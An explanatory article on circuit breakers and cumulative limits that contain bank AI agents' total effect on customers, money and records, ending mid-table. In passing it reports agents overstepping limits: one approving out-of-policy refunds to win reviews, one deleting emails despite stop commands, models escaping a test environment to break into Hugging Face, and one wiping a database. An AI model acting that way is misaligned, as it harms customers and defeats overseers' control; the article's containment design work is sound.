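# Circuit breakers that limit the cumulative impact and speed of automated agents on customer accounts and financial records

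## How permitted actions can add up to harm

A circuit breaker for an automated agent is a control outside the agent that automatically reduces what the agent may do when its total effect on customers, money or records grows too large or too fast. The name comes from household wiring, where a kettle, an oven and a heater may each draw a safe current but together overheat the wire that feeds them. The breaker cuts the supply when the combined current is too high. An agent here is software, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools without a person approving each one. An action is one call that reads or changes an account or a record, such as looking up a balance, refunding a fee or correcting a payment instruction.

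Banks already run software of this kind. According to ABA Banking Journal's *From process efficiency to 'digital employees'* (2025), Robin Vince, chief executive of the custody bank BNY, told a conference in November 2025 that the bank had more than 100 "digital employees". Some of them diagnose and repair payment instructions that lack key details, and human employees review the work. JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* argues that older AI systems informed decisions whereas agents act on them, so controls must also operate at the point of execution.

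The usual control on an agent's actions is an authorization check. When the agent proposes a call, the check compares it with a list of rules, such as whether the agent may use that tool, whether the customer's account is open, and whether the amount is within the limit. If the call meets every rule, it goes through, and the check starts over with the next call. A rule that applies to each action on its own, such as "no refund above $50", is a per-action limit.

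### A refund agent that breaks no rule

A hypothetical bank lets its agent refund account fees of up to $50 each. When a customer complains about a fee, the agent checks the bank's refund policy and refunds the fee if it qualifies. In normal use, the agent makes 40 refunds an hour, averaging $20 each, over a ten-hour day. This totals $800 an hour and $8,000 a day.

An employee edits the policy and accidentally drops a condition, so almost anyone who has paid a fee now qualifies for a refund. The agent works through the customer list at two customers a second. After 200 seconds, its refunds reach the total for an ordinary day. Within an hour, it has made 7,200 refunds worth $144,000, 180 times the normal hourly amount.

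No refund exceeded $50, and the average was still $20. An auditor who pulled any one of the 7,200 records would find the right tool used to refund a real fee on a real account, for an allowed amount and under a policy in force at the time.

The check was no help because it limited the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. With a per-action limit of *c*, the total after *n* refunds can be as high as *n* × *c*. Lowering *c* reduces this maximum only in proportion. At two refunds a second, a $50 limit allows up to $360,000 an hour and a $25 limit allows up to $180,000, but the lower limit also turns away customers with a valid claim to $40.

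A more accurate check would fail in the same way. Suppose refund number 1 and refund number 7,200 are alike in amount, fee and account type. A check whose only input is the current request must treat both the same way, so it either refuses the first, which was legitimate, or allows the last.

### The cumulative sum violation

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines this failure as any case in which every step of a workflow satisfies the policy for that step, but the execution as a whole violates the policy for the workflow. One of the paper's four types, the cumulative sum violation, occurs when individually compliant actions together cross a threshold and no gate tests the total. A gate is a step that tests a condition and directs the work according to the result.

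Kurady and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys office supplies. Company policy requires approval for any purchase above $100 and caps daily spending at $250. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. None of them needs approval, but together they come to $270, which exceeds the daily cap. As a legal precedent, they cite the rules on structuring, the practice of splitting a sum into related transactions that each stay under a threshold. Those rules also apply to the sequence of transactions, though in the purchasing example nobody is splitting anything on purpose. Earlier research on this kind of failure mostly assumed an attacker who cuts a forbidden task into harmless pieces, while Kurady and colleagues focus on ordinary operation, of which the refund agent is another example.

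The remedy depends on what is missing. In a related fault called threshold laundering, a gate for the total exists but runs too early. For example, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The gate runs when recorded losses are $210,000 and lets the account through. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, and the insurer automatically quotes on an account with $285,000 of losses. The repair is to run the gate again before committing. The purchasing agent has no gate for the total, so someone has to build one, along with a running total that persists from one action to the next.

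Having the authorization check look up the day's total before each refund fixes this problem, but the check then depends on a record of all earlier events. Kurady and colleagues concede that aliases and multiple accounts can put the wrong events into a total, and that late or out-of-order events can leave the check's result uncertain.

The argument is conceptual and uses constructed cases, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens. The definition also assumes that someone has written down a limit on the total. The purchasing company had one in its $250 rule, but the invented bank has only its $50 rule, so its agent violates nothing during the faulty hour even though the bank loses $144,000. Before the bank can build a gate, it has to decide on a tolerance, which is the largest loss or reach it accepts before a person has looked. Reach is the number of distinct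 customers or accounts affected in a period. From the tolerance, the bank can derive a cumulative limit, which is a ceiling on the total of many actions over a stated period, or window.

The problem gets worse with more agents. In a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), a thousand agents each stayed within their own limits but together reached 48 times the fleet's tolerance.

### How a breaker differs from other limits

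Most institutions that run agents will already have some limits, and several of these would have helped the invented bank. A plain rate limit caps the number of calls in a period. Set at twice the agent's normal pace, it would have allowed 80 refunds in the faulty hour instead of 7,200, giving the bank most of the protection it needed that morning. But it counts calls regardless of their content. Eighty refunds at the full $50 come to $4,000 an hour and $40,000 over a ten-hour day, five times the usual total, and the same can happen again the next day. If the agent has a tool that corrects a whole list of accounts at once, the entire list counts as one call. A rate limiter also tends to hold back only the excess calls, so a faulty agent may keep working at the permitted pace without anyone investigating.

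A spending budget sets a total for a period, and each refund draws it down. A daily budget of $8,000 would have run out 200 seconds into the incident, after 400 customers. This limits the total spent but doesn't account for how quickly it is spent, and it misses actions that cost nothing at the time, such as changing an address or a fee code. The simulated refund desk in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) offers a rough comparison between a fixed cap and a budget. Under the cap, the simulator released about 75% of the agent's possible authority and recorded a loss of $287. With the budget set at 700, it released 77% and the loss fell to $147. The simulator had only five customer-service scenarios, including a routine return and a request to delete an account, so the result is relevant to which kinds of action to allow but hardly at all to accumulation across thousands of customers.

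A kill switch stops the agent altogether, but usually a person has to notice the problem and throw the switch. If staff at the invented bank took half an hour to do so, the agent would already have issued 3,600 refunds totaling $72,000. The bank would also need a fallback for the customers the agent was serving.

A breaker can use the measurements behind all of these, tracking money, customers, records and speed together. When any one of them reaches its trip level, the value at which the breaker acts, the breaker changes the agent's authority without waiting for a person. For example, the refund agent might no longer be able to pay refunds but still prepare them for an employee to approve.

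Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a related pattern called Blast Radius Control. It nests several layers of containment, from a sandbox around the process out to rate limits and budget caps, and they intend it partly for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". They note that tighter containment limits what an agent can do, so the designer has to find the tightest setting that still lets it do its job. The same tradeoff applies to circuit breakers.

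### The three-state breaker in software

Software engineers already use the term circuit breaker for a narrower device, which protects one program from the failures of another. Suppose the refund service depends on a ledger service. The breaker sits between the two and has three states:

- **Closed.** As in a closed electrical circuit, calls flow. The breaker counts the calls that fail or time out, and when failures reach a set number or share it opens.
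- **Open.** The breaker rejects every call at once. This spares the ledger service a pile of retries while it is struggling, and spares the refund service the wait.
- **Half-open.** After a fixed pause the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed it closes again. If they fail it reopens and the pause starts over.

A circuit breaker that trips on failed calls would not have stopped the refund agent during the faulty hour, because all 7,200 refunds succeeded. To limit cumulative impact, a breaker has to count successful calls.

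Recovery is also a problem. In the half-open test, a successful call counts as evidence that the system is healthy. That is reasonable when the fault is an overloaded server that will recover by itself, but a bad policy edit stays in place until somebody finds and fixes it. If the test ran before then, the trial refunds would go through without error, the breaker would close, and the agent would go back to refunding two customers a second.

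A delay also does more harm when the breaker limits impact. If a technical breaker opens a few seconds late, some calls time out, and the program can usually retry them. If an impact breaker acts late, refunds have already reached customers, and the bank must either recover the money or absorb the loss. The further impact between crossing the trip level and the restriction taking effect is called the overshoot. In the running example, ten seconds of overshoot cost $400 and affect 20 customers. A bank may well want both breakers, because a technical breaker that responds to a ledger outage does not protect against a mistaken policy.

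### What US banks were doing in late 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on October 22, that major US banks were detecting third-party agents inside customer accounts, generally because customers had shared their login details. Some of the agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley began blocking third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi also restricted them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that he received daily reports of blocked attempts and that the numbers were fairly small. The article adds that no confirmed report showed a customer losing money.

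Mills found that most banks allowed read-only access or were moving towards it, so that an agent could look at an account without changing it. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* describes how Citi, for instance, barred outside agents from logging in but permitted limited reading through approved data providers. Read-only access prevents harmful refunds and transfers, but it also removes most of the reason to deploy an agent that serves customers, so it is of little use to a bank that wants its own agent to pay refunds.

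A month later, on November 23, Reuters reported in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) that several large and mid-sized banks were tightening controls on their internal agents. The changes followed a July incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four sources said banks were limiting what these agents could reach and separating them from critical systems.

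Two of the measures come close to cumulative limits. One source said that banks were limiting how long an agent could keep working. According to one source in the fuller Hindustan Times text of the same report, they were also limiting how much work an agent could do, to reduce the cost and the potential damage if it went wrong. Neither source gave figures, and it is unclear whether "work" meant tasks, money or customers. A time limit alone would have done little to protect the invented bank, whose agent needed only an hour.

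The evidence on kill switches is firmer. Four sources told Reuters that banks were reviewing switches to disconnect a malfunctioning agent and to identify any processes it had started. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about such controls in routine examinations, The Daily Record (2026) reported in June. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests that many banks had little to show them. An interviewee in that article said that a model may change something very small in its dealings with each customer, and that the change scales over time until the bank has a problem. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase called many practices for governing agents "nascent" and not yet uniform across the industry.

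The sources in the November report knew of no bank affected by "such incidents", which in context means escapes like the one at Hugging Face. This does not rule out that a bank's agent had paid wrong refunds or altered records while staying within its permissions.

### Documented cases

A limited search found no reliable, documented case of an agent wrongly changing large numbers of customer or financial records through permitted actions. The closest match is a second-hand account in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, where Todd retells a CNBC story about a customer-service agent that began approving refunds outside company policy. After one customer who received a refund left a positive review, the agent pursued more positive reviews, and the refunds continued for weeks before anyone noticed. Todd doesn't name the company or say how many refunds the agent approved or how much they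 totaled. Because the refunds broke company policy, a good check on each one might have stopped them, unlike the actions at the invented bank.

Better-known incidents follow a different pattern. The coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in April in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. A per-action rule could have blocked that destructive operation, while counting modest changes would not have helped. The security vendor Cyera counted 344 enterprise cases of damage by AI agents among 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, according to AI Pulse Daily Brief. That total covers all kinds of operational damage, so it gives no rate for wrong changes to accounts. The familiar precedent for a large loss from rapid transactions that each looked valid is still the 2012 incident at the trading firm Knight Capital, which involved conventional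 software.

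## Counting customers, money, records and speed

A breaker compares running totals with limits, so the bank has to define the totals before it can choose the limits. Four measures cover most of the harm an agent can do through permitted actions: reach, money, record impact and speed. Each is calculated over *A*, the set of actions the agent completed within the window.

### Reach

Reach is the number of distinct customers affected by the actions in *A*. An agent that refunds two fees to one customer and one fee to another has made three refunds but has a reach of two. To compute reach, the bank needs every action to carry a customer identifier that stands for a person rather than an account. A customer with three accounts is then counted once, and an error on a joint account held by two people adds both of them to the count.

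Suppose the agent wrongly credits 5,000 customers with $1 each. The credits total $5,000, which is less than the $8,000 the agent refunds on an ordinary day, so a money limit set near the usual total would not trip. But the agent's reach is 5,000 customers, compared with 400 on an ordinary day. The bank must now reverse 5,000 entries and write to 5,000 people. At six minutes a customer, that takes 500 hours of staff time, which probably costs more than the credits did.

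An agent can affect many customers by changing a single record. If it edits a fee code that 30,000 customers' accounts share, it changes one record and moves no money that day. To get the right figure, the bank has to count all the customers who depend on the code. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft on how to describe an agent's limits in a standard form. It lists "population scope", the range of parties the agent affects, among the risks to record for each agent. A written profile gives the range the bank expects, but the breaker needs the actual number while the agent is working.

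Reach counts the customers an agent affects, not how many times it acts on each one. If the agent refunds $50 to the same customer 200 times, its reach is one, but the bank has paid out $10,000.

### Money

Money is the sum of the absolute amounts of the actions in *A*:

*M* = Σ |*m*(*a*)|

Here *m*(*a*) is the amount that action *a* moves, positive for a credit and negative for a debit. Without the absolute value, errors in opposite directions cancel. A wrong $20 credit to one customer and a wrong $20 debit from another net to zero, yet both accounts are wrong. A thousand such pairs still net to zero, but the absolute total is $40,000. The net figure is also worth keeping because it shows what the bank has gained or lost.

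The data come from the bank's ledger, and the bank has to decide how to count some actions. A transfer between two customers appears as both a debit and a credit, so adding up both entries counts it twice. Reversing a wrong refund moves money again, so the cleanup after an incident can trip the breaker unless the bank totals its corrections separately. Some actions have a value even though no money moves at the time. For example, in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) count a change to a credit limit by the size of the change.

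### Record impact

Many harmful actions have no dollar value, so a running total of money would not include them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes the case of an alignment director at Meta whose OpenClaw agent, a personal assistant program, began deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

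Record impact is the number of records that the actions in *A* read, edited or deleted, with a separate count for each type of action. The counts have to be separate because reads are so common. If the refund agent looks up five records for every refund it makes, a combined count would consist mostly of lookups, and a few dozen deletions would be hard to notice. Reads still need their own limit, since an agent that opens thousands of files it doesn't need may be exposing private data.

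Some edits also do more harm than others. A case note is easy to correct, but a wrong change to a customer's address can send a new card to a stranger. For actions without a price, Aldridge and Krawciw have each institution define its own severity scale. Hsu and colleagues grade twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence, which could serve as a starting point. Drafts for a person to review are fully reversible, internal notes are reversible, and closing a case is only partly reversible. Messages to customers are hard to take back, and payments are irreversible. Changing access permissions is worse still, because it can also expand what the agent can do next.

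These grades give an order but no quantities. To add unlike actions together, the bank must give each type a weight, *w*, and multiply it by the number of records, *n*:

*I* = Σ *w*(*a*) × *n*(*a*)

If an edit weighs 1 and a deletion weighs 20, one deletion uses as much of the limit as twenty edits. Nobody can derive the weight of 20 from data alone. A bank that cannot defend its weights can instead set a separate limit for each class of action. It then has more limits to maintain but does not have to decide how many edits equal a deletion.

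The right weight also depends on the database. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, let small language models work in nine database systems, then ran whatever recovery each system offered and counted the records that stayed lost. With default settings, Apache Cassandra lost no protected records permanently in 432 trials, because it takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. MySQL and SQLite lost some in 15% of trials. This gap is partly due to the test setup, which had cleared a log that MySQL might have used to rebuild the data. In more than half of all trials with losses, only a backup copy was gone. In a separate test with scripted mistakes, the vendors' minimum backup setup restored every protected record on all four systems tested. A deletion from a table with a tested backup should therefore get a lower weight than the same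 deletion from a table without one.

### Speed

Speed is the number of actions of one type per unit of time, measured over a short window such as a minute. To measure it, the bank needs a label for each action's type and a reliable timestamp, preferably from the system that carries out the action.

Counting calls by type matters because routine calls can hide a change in the risky ones. Suppose the refund agent makes 560 lookups and 40 refunds in an ordinary hour. If refunds triple to 120, total calls rise 13%, from 600 to 680, which could just reflect a busy hour.

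In the faulty hour, speed is the first measure to look abnormal. The agent makes ten refunds in the first five seconds, but ten refunds normally take it 15 minutes. They total about $200, so the money refunded and the number of customers reached are still far below a normal day's totals.

Speed is most dangerous when an agent is hard to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also describes a bot at an Australian telecommunications firm that kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot did not recall the technicians it had already sent.

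A speed limit does little against a slow fault. If the agent makes ten extra refunds an hour, a busy morning could explain the difference, but over 30 days of ten hours each, the extra refunds come to $60,000. Detecting that loss requires a money total over a longer window. None of the four measures detects an agent that makes the usual number of refunds to the wrong people, so someone has to review individual cases to find that fault.

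### A ceiling on one action and a ceiling on many

Aldridge and Krawciw propose two ceilings for customer-facing agents, such as those that authorize refunds or resolve disputes. Each action *a* has a magnitude *v*(*a*), in dollars where possible and otherwise on the severity scale. The first ceiling is a per-action limit. The agent may carry out *a* without approval only if

*v*(*a*) ≤ *κ*

Larger actions go to a human approver. The second is a cumulative limit over a rolling window of length Δ that ends at the present moment *t*:

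Σ *v*(*a*) ≤ *K*, for all actions *a* between *t* − Δ and *t*

If the sum exceeds *K*, the agent must stop acting on its own until people have reviewed what happened. For the refund agent, the bank already has a *κ* of $50 but has no *K*.

Aldridge and Krawciw would give a lower *κ* to agents that act without a person in the loop and to actions that are hard to undo. They also want people outside the agent's development team to share control of both ceilings, since a team responsible for how well the agent serves customers has a reason to set them high. The rolling ceiling is a design proposal that their simulations don't test. The simulations cover drifting trading and fraud models and traders who crowd into the same positions.

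A dollar ceiling *K* does not control the other measures. With *K* at $1,600, the agent could pay 32 refunds of $50 or credit $1 to each of 1,600 customers. The bank therefore needs a ceiling for each measure. The same formula works for record impact if *v* is the weighted number of records, and for speed if *v* is 1 for every action of the chosen type. It doesn't work for reach, because how much an action adds to reach depends on whom the agent has already affected. For example, a second refund to the same customer adds nothing.

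Combining the four measures into one risk score could let a drop in lookups offset a rise in deletions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, avoids this problem when comparing two versions of an agent's authority. One version counts as tighter only if it is no more permissive in any dimension, so some pairs can't be ranked. But a combined score can catch several moderate rises at once. Kurady and colleagues describe a loan application whose income check, amount and debt ratio each pass, while the credit-risk score they feed into is high enough to require a referral. A bank can use a combined score this way, provided it also keeps a separate ceiling on each measure.

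### Pricing an action by what stays lost

A money total at face value treats a $50 fee credit and a $50 outgoing transfer alike. If the credit was a mistake, the bank can usually reverse it within its own books. Once a transfer to another bank has settled, the money is in someone else's account, and getting it back depends on the other bank and the recipient. The two actions differ in residual loss, which is what remains lost after reversal, recovery and compensation. If *r* is the share of the value *v* that the bank recovers, then

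residual loss = *v* × (1 − *r*)

If the bank recovers 90% of wrong credits and 10% of wrong transfers, the residual loss is $5 on a wrong $50 credit and $45 on a wrong $50 transfer. The transfer should therefore count nine times as much toward the limit.

*The Irreversibility Budget* bases its cumulative limit on this idea. Because recovery varies, it charges a cautious estimate of the loss instead of the average. In its simulation of purchasing agents, the company recovers 75% of a purchase on average, so a $15,000 order leaves an average loss of $3,750. The charge against the budget is $7,800, or 52% of the order, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. When some purchases were refundable and others final, this method let the agents complete 1.8 times as much business by value as a cap on face value did. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the purchases became more alike, and it depends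 on the estimates being accurate.

A circuit breaker should weigh an action by how hard it will be to reverse by the time somebody could realistically step in. The bank may be able to cancel a pending transfer easily, but an hour later the transfer may have settled.

A bank can also recover a smaller share of its losses when many agents fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates a fleet of customer-operations agents and assumes that the recoverable share falls from 85% to 25% when a shared trigger makes many of them go wrong at once. It assumes that irreversible external transfers are never recoverable. These are inputs to the model, not findings. With the assumed fall in the recoverable share, the share that stays lost rises from 15% to 75%, so a price based on ordinary days would be too low by a factor of five. The invented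 bank could have the same problem. Staff can reverse a single wrong credit the same afternoon, but if there are 7,200, many customers will have spent the money before anyone gets to their account.

Residual loss should not replace the other totals. The 5,000 wrong credits of $1 are almost fully reversible, so their residual loss is close to zero, but the bank still has to make 5,000 corrections.

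### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

Every total needs a rule for when old actions stop counting. Suppose the bank allows 80 refunds an hour, twice the normal pace. Three common ways to enforce this limit give quite different results.

A **fixed window** counts refunds by the clock hour. Each refund adds one to a counter, the system refuses further refunds when the counter reaches 80, and the counter returns to zero at the start of every hour. This takes little computation and is easy to explain, but an agent can make about twice the limit in a 60-minute period that spans a reset. Suppose the agent has made 40 ordinary refunds since 10:00 when the fault begins at 10:59:40. At two refunds a second, it makes another 40 by 11:00:00 and reaches the limit. The counter then resets, and the agent makes 80 more by 11:00:40. It has now made 120 refunds in one minute and nearly 160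 in the past 60 minutes.

A **sliding window** has no reset. The system stores the time of each refund. When a new request arrives, the system discards entries more than an hour old, counts the rest, and allows the refund if the count is below 80. In the same incident, the agent makes 40 wrong refunds in the first 20 seconds and then has to wait for earlier entries to expire. To limit the total money refunded, the system also stores the amounts and adds them up.

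Storing every entry is easy at 80 an hour but can be difficult at millions. A common shortcut keeps only two counters, one for the current clock hour and one for the previous, and assumes that the previous hour's refunds were evenly spread. At 11:30, half of the previous hour is still in the window, so the shortcut counts half of its 80 refunds, or 40. The true number is about 60, because the burst came at the end of the hour. The system will have allowed 40 new refunds by 11:30 instead of about 20, bringing the total to about 100. Sixty one-minute counters are more accurate and still take almost no space.

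A **token bucket** directly limits how fast the agent can make refunds. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate *q*. Each refund uses one token, and the agent must wait when the bucket is empty. Over any period of length *T*, the agent can make at most *b* + *qT* refunds. With ten tokens and a refill of 80 an hour, the faulty agent empties the bucket in about five seconds and can then make one refund every 45 seconds. Tokens can also stand for dollars, so a $50 refund uses 50 tokens.

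The table shows how many refunds the faulty agent makes under each method, counting from 10:59:40.

| Method | First minute | First hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 80 an hour | 120 | 120 |
| Sliding window, 80 an hour | about 40 | 80 |
| Token bucket, 10 tokens plus 80 an hour | 11 | 90 |

The token bucket is best at containing bursts. But like any rate limiter, it holds back only the excess, so a breaker should treat an empty bucket as a sign of trouble, not just a reason to wait. The sliding window suits money and reach, where the total over the period matters.

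No single window length covers every fault. An hourly limit of 80 still lets the agent make twice its normal number of refunds every day. *The Irreversibility Budget* uses short windows to contain bursts and long windows to contain slow campaigns. When the simulated attacker spread its actions over three windows and the budget reset for each, 72% of the campaign got through. Adding one flat budget for the whole period did not solve the problem, because it either blocked the agents' ordinary work or had no effect. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, checks each payment against rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, which include amounts reserved for pending payments.

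### Counting distinct customers

Reach, the number of different customers affected within the time window, is harder to total than money because the system must check whether it has already counted each customer. The exact method keeps a list of customer identifiers, each with the time of the latest action that affected that customer. When a new action arrives, the system updates the customer's time or, if the customer isn't listed, adds an entry. It removes a customer once the latest action is older than the window, so the number of entries equals the reach.

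The list for one refund agent is tiny. Even a list of ten million customers, at 16 bytes each, takes only about 160 megabytes. The total grows large when a large institution keeps separate lists for hundreds of agents, several types of action and several time windows.

Approximate counting saves most of that space. The best-known method, HyperLogLog, passes each customer identifier through a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking string of zeros and ones. About one string in 1,024 begins with ten zeros, so if the longest run of leading zeros so far is ten, the agent has probably affected about a thousand customers. A repeat customer produces the same string, which leaves the longest run unchanged, so the method counts each person once. A single run of zeros gives a very rough estimate, so HyperLogLog divides the customers among thousands of small registers, stores the longest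 run in each and combines the results. With 16,384 registers, it needs about 12 kilobytes and has a typical error of about 0.8%, or 40 customers in 5,000.

To merge two such counts, the system keeps the larger of the two values for each register. Customers whom both agents affected still count once, whereas adding the two counts would include them twice. The method cannot remove a customer whose last action has expired, so a sliding window needs a separate count for each short interval, and the system must merge these counts.

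The more serious drawback of an approximate count is that it doesn't identify the affected customers, whose names the bank needs to correct their accounts after an incident. An exact list is therefore better for any action that changes an account. Approximate counts are good enough for lookups or for comparing activity across a large fleet.

### Whose total to keep

The totals so far have each covered one agent, but an agent may hand work to others. Suppose the refund agent has used $1,500 of a $1,600 limit and passes the remaining customers to three helpers. If each helper starts from zero with the same limit, the three can pay out another $4,800.

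*Bounded Agents* (2026) closes this gap by having each helper inherit what its parent has already used. It gives every resource a score between 0 and 1 for the harm that access to it could spread, and an agent may use a resource only if the score fits within its remaining budget. Since a helper can only add to the consumption it inherits, it can never do more than its parent could. However, the proof covers only a single chain from parent to child. If three helpers each inherited their own copy of the $1,500, each would have $100 left and together they could spend $300. To prevent that, all three must draw on the same total.

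A **workflow** total covers all the agents working on one process, such as fee complaints. A limit on this total helps protect other processes from a fault in that one. In a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget*, one rogue workflow used so much of a shared budget that a neighboring workflow could complete only 48% of its work. When each workflow was limited to 60% of the budget, the neighboring workflow completed 89%.

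A **customer** total adds up everything the bank's agents do to one person. It catches the 200 refunds to a single account, even if a refund agent, a disputes agent and a loyalty agent each issued some of them. *AESP* instead keeps its totals per agent and per asset. An agent that works in dollars and euros therefore has two separate allowances, and a customer who deals with several agents can draw on each agent's allowances.

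A **model version** total covers every agent that runs on the same underlying model. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend monitoring these agents together because a vendor update may change how all of them behave at once. Suppose ten agents share a model, and each one's hourly refunds normally vary by about 30%. If they vary independently, the combined total varies by only about 10%, because highs and lows partly cancel. If an update then raises every agent's refunds by half, none of them reaches a limit set at twice its normal pace, but the combined total rises above normal by about five times its usual variation. To keep this total, the bank has to log the model version with every action. Hsu and colleagues include the version in a deployed agent's identity, and they note that a faulty shared component would affect every agent on a platform without showing up in any single agent's profile.

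Finally, an **institution** total covers all agents, since the bank bears their combined losses. The totals overlap by design, so a $20 refund counts toward the totals for the agent, workflow, customer, model version and bank. The breaker acts as soon as any of them reaches its limit.

### Why one bulk call counts as many

An agent can often change thousands of records with one instruction. A database command can correct one customer's fee or every customer's, depending on a condition at the end. The totals should be the same whether the agent makes the changes in one call or many, so a call that credits 5,000 accounts must add 5,000 to the count of accounts reached, the full sum credited to the money total, 5,000 to the count of record edits, and 5,000 to the count used to measure the speed of credits.

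In 23 of the 57 trials with losses that Kaya and colleagues recorded on Valkey, a system that stores data in memory, the model emptied the production data with a single command it had meant for test data. The experiment's setup made this mistake easy, because every connection started in the production database.

The bank can get the number in time by first counting the records that match the condition, then running the change on exactly those records. Commands that drop or empty a whole table often return no useful count, so the breaker should count every record in the table toward the limit. Deleting a customer may also delete linked accounts and notes, which the total should include.

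The count should come from the database, never from the agent's own report. Kaya and colleagues got no usable report from the agent in at least a fifth of the trials with damage, usually because it reached its turn limit before writing one. Kurady and colleagues likewise recompute totals from the original events, because intermediate summaries may have left something out.

The fixed cap in *Insuring Every Action* limits the number of rows, the amount or the number of recipients in a single action. Like the $50 refund limit, it doesn't limit the total across actions, so an agent capped at 100 rows per call can still change 5,000 accounts in 50 calls.

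## Checking the running total before an action commits

On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders for shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold $3.15 billion more than it had bought. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

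Knight's order router failed to keep a working running total. The router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old piece of its code, which Knight stopped using in 2003, had counted the shares bought so far and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that still switched on the old code on the missed server. That server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already full. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were full, but the information never reached the router.

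Knight had a limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to these orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so they would have passed that limit almost at once, but nothing connected the limit to the router. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades, fell behind when volume was high, raised no alerts and didn't display the limits. Senior staff saw the account filling up at the open but couldn't quickly tell why. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code on those too.

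The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, partly because it had no firm-wide threshold that would automatically stop the router from sending orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The invented bank could make the same mistake by computing its totals correctly but only showing them on a dashboard. At two refunds a second, the faulty agent pays out $1,200 in the half minute it takes someone to read the screen and pick up the phone.

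### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold "in the aggregate". According to the adopting release in the Federal Register, the control must automatically reject the order before it is sent to the exchange.

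The threshold applies to orders entered, not to completed trades. A customer with a $5 million limit and $4.8 million of open orders has $200,000 left, even if none of those orders has traded. One commenter on the proposed rule asked the SEC to count only completed trades and to have open orders canceled once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because exposure can build up very quickly in electronic markets. It did let brokers discount open orders if they use a reasonable model to estimate how many are likely to trade and keep checking the model's accuracy.

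SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may not send an excessive order and then immediately cancel it, a method known as "chase and cancel", because the order could trade first. The staff's answers are not binding rules, but the reasoning applies equally to a bank that pays refunds and then tries to recover the money.

The rule also requires controls on erroneous and duplicate orders, and the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits. Without that control, a customer with market access "would be policing itself", in the words of the Federal Register release. A circuit breaker should likewise be outside the agent, so that the agent isn't policing itself.

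Rule 15c3-5 covers securities orders, not fee refunds. But the bank can copy its method and count a refund toward the running total as soon as the agent asks to pay it.

### Reserve, confirm and cancel

To count a refund that early, the bank needs somewhere to record money the agent is about to spend. A reservation is an amount set aside from a cumulative limit before an action runs. Hotels do something similar when they hold $200 on a guest's card at check-in. The bank keeps its reservations in a ledger separate from its accounting books. For each limit, this ledger stores the amount already spent and the amount reserved, and the remaining room is

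room = limit − spent − reserved

When the agent proposes a $50 refund, the bank's software sends the ledger a request to reserve $50. If there is room under the limit, the ledger adds $50 to the reserved amount and returns a reservation number, and the payment can start. After the payment succeeds, the software confirms the reservation, which moves the $50 from reserved to spent. If it fails, the software cancels the reservation and the $50 becomes available again. Database designers have used this technique, called escrow, since the 1980s.

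One refund counts toward several limits at once. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler give a procedure that first checks every ledger from the agent through its workflow to the institution. It adds the charge to every ledger if they all have room, and otherwise denies the action and leaves them unchanged. The table shows how a $50 refund is checked against three hourly limits at the invented bank. Each cell gives dollars spent plus dollars reserved.

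| Step | Agent, limit $1,600 | Workflow, limit $3,000 | Bank, limit $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 1,200 + 0 | 2,100 + 0 | 6,500 + 0 |
| After reserving | 1,200 + 50 | 2,100 + 50 | 6,500 + 50 |
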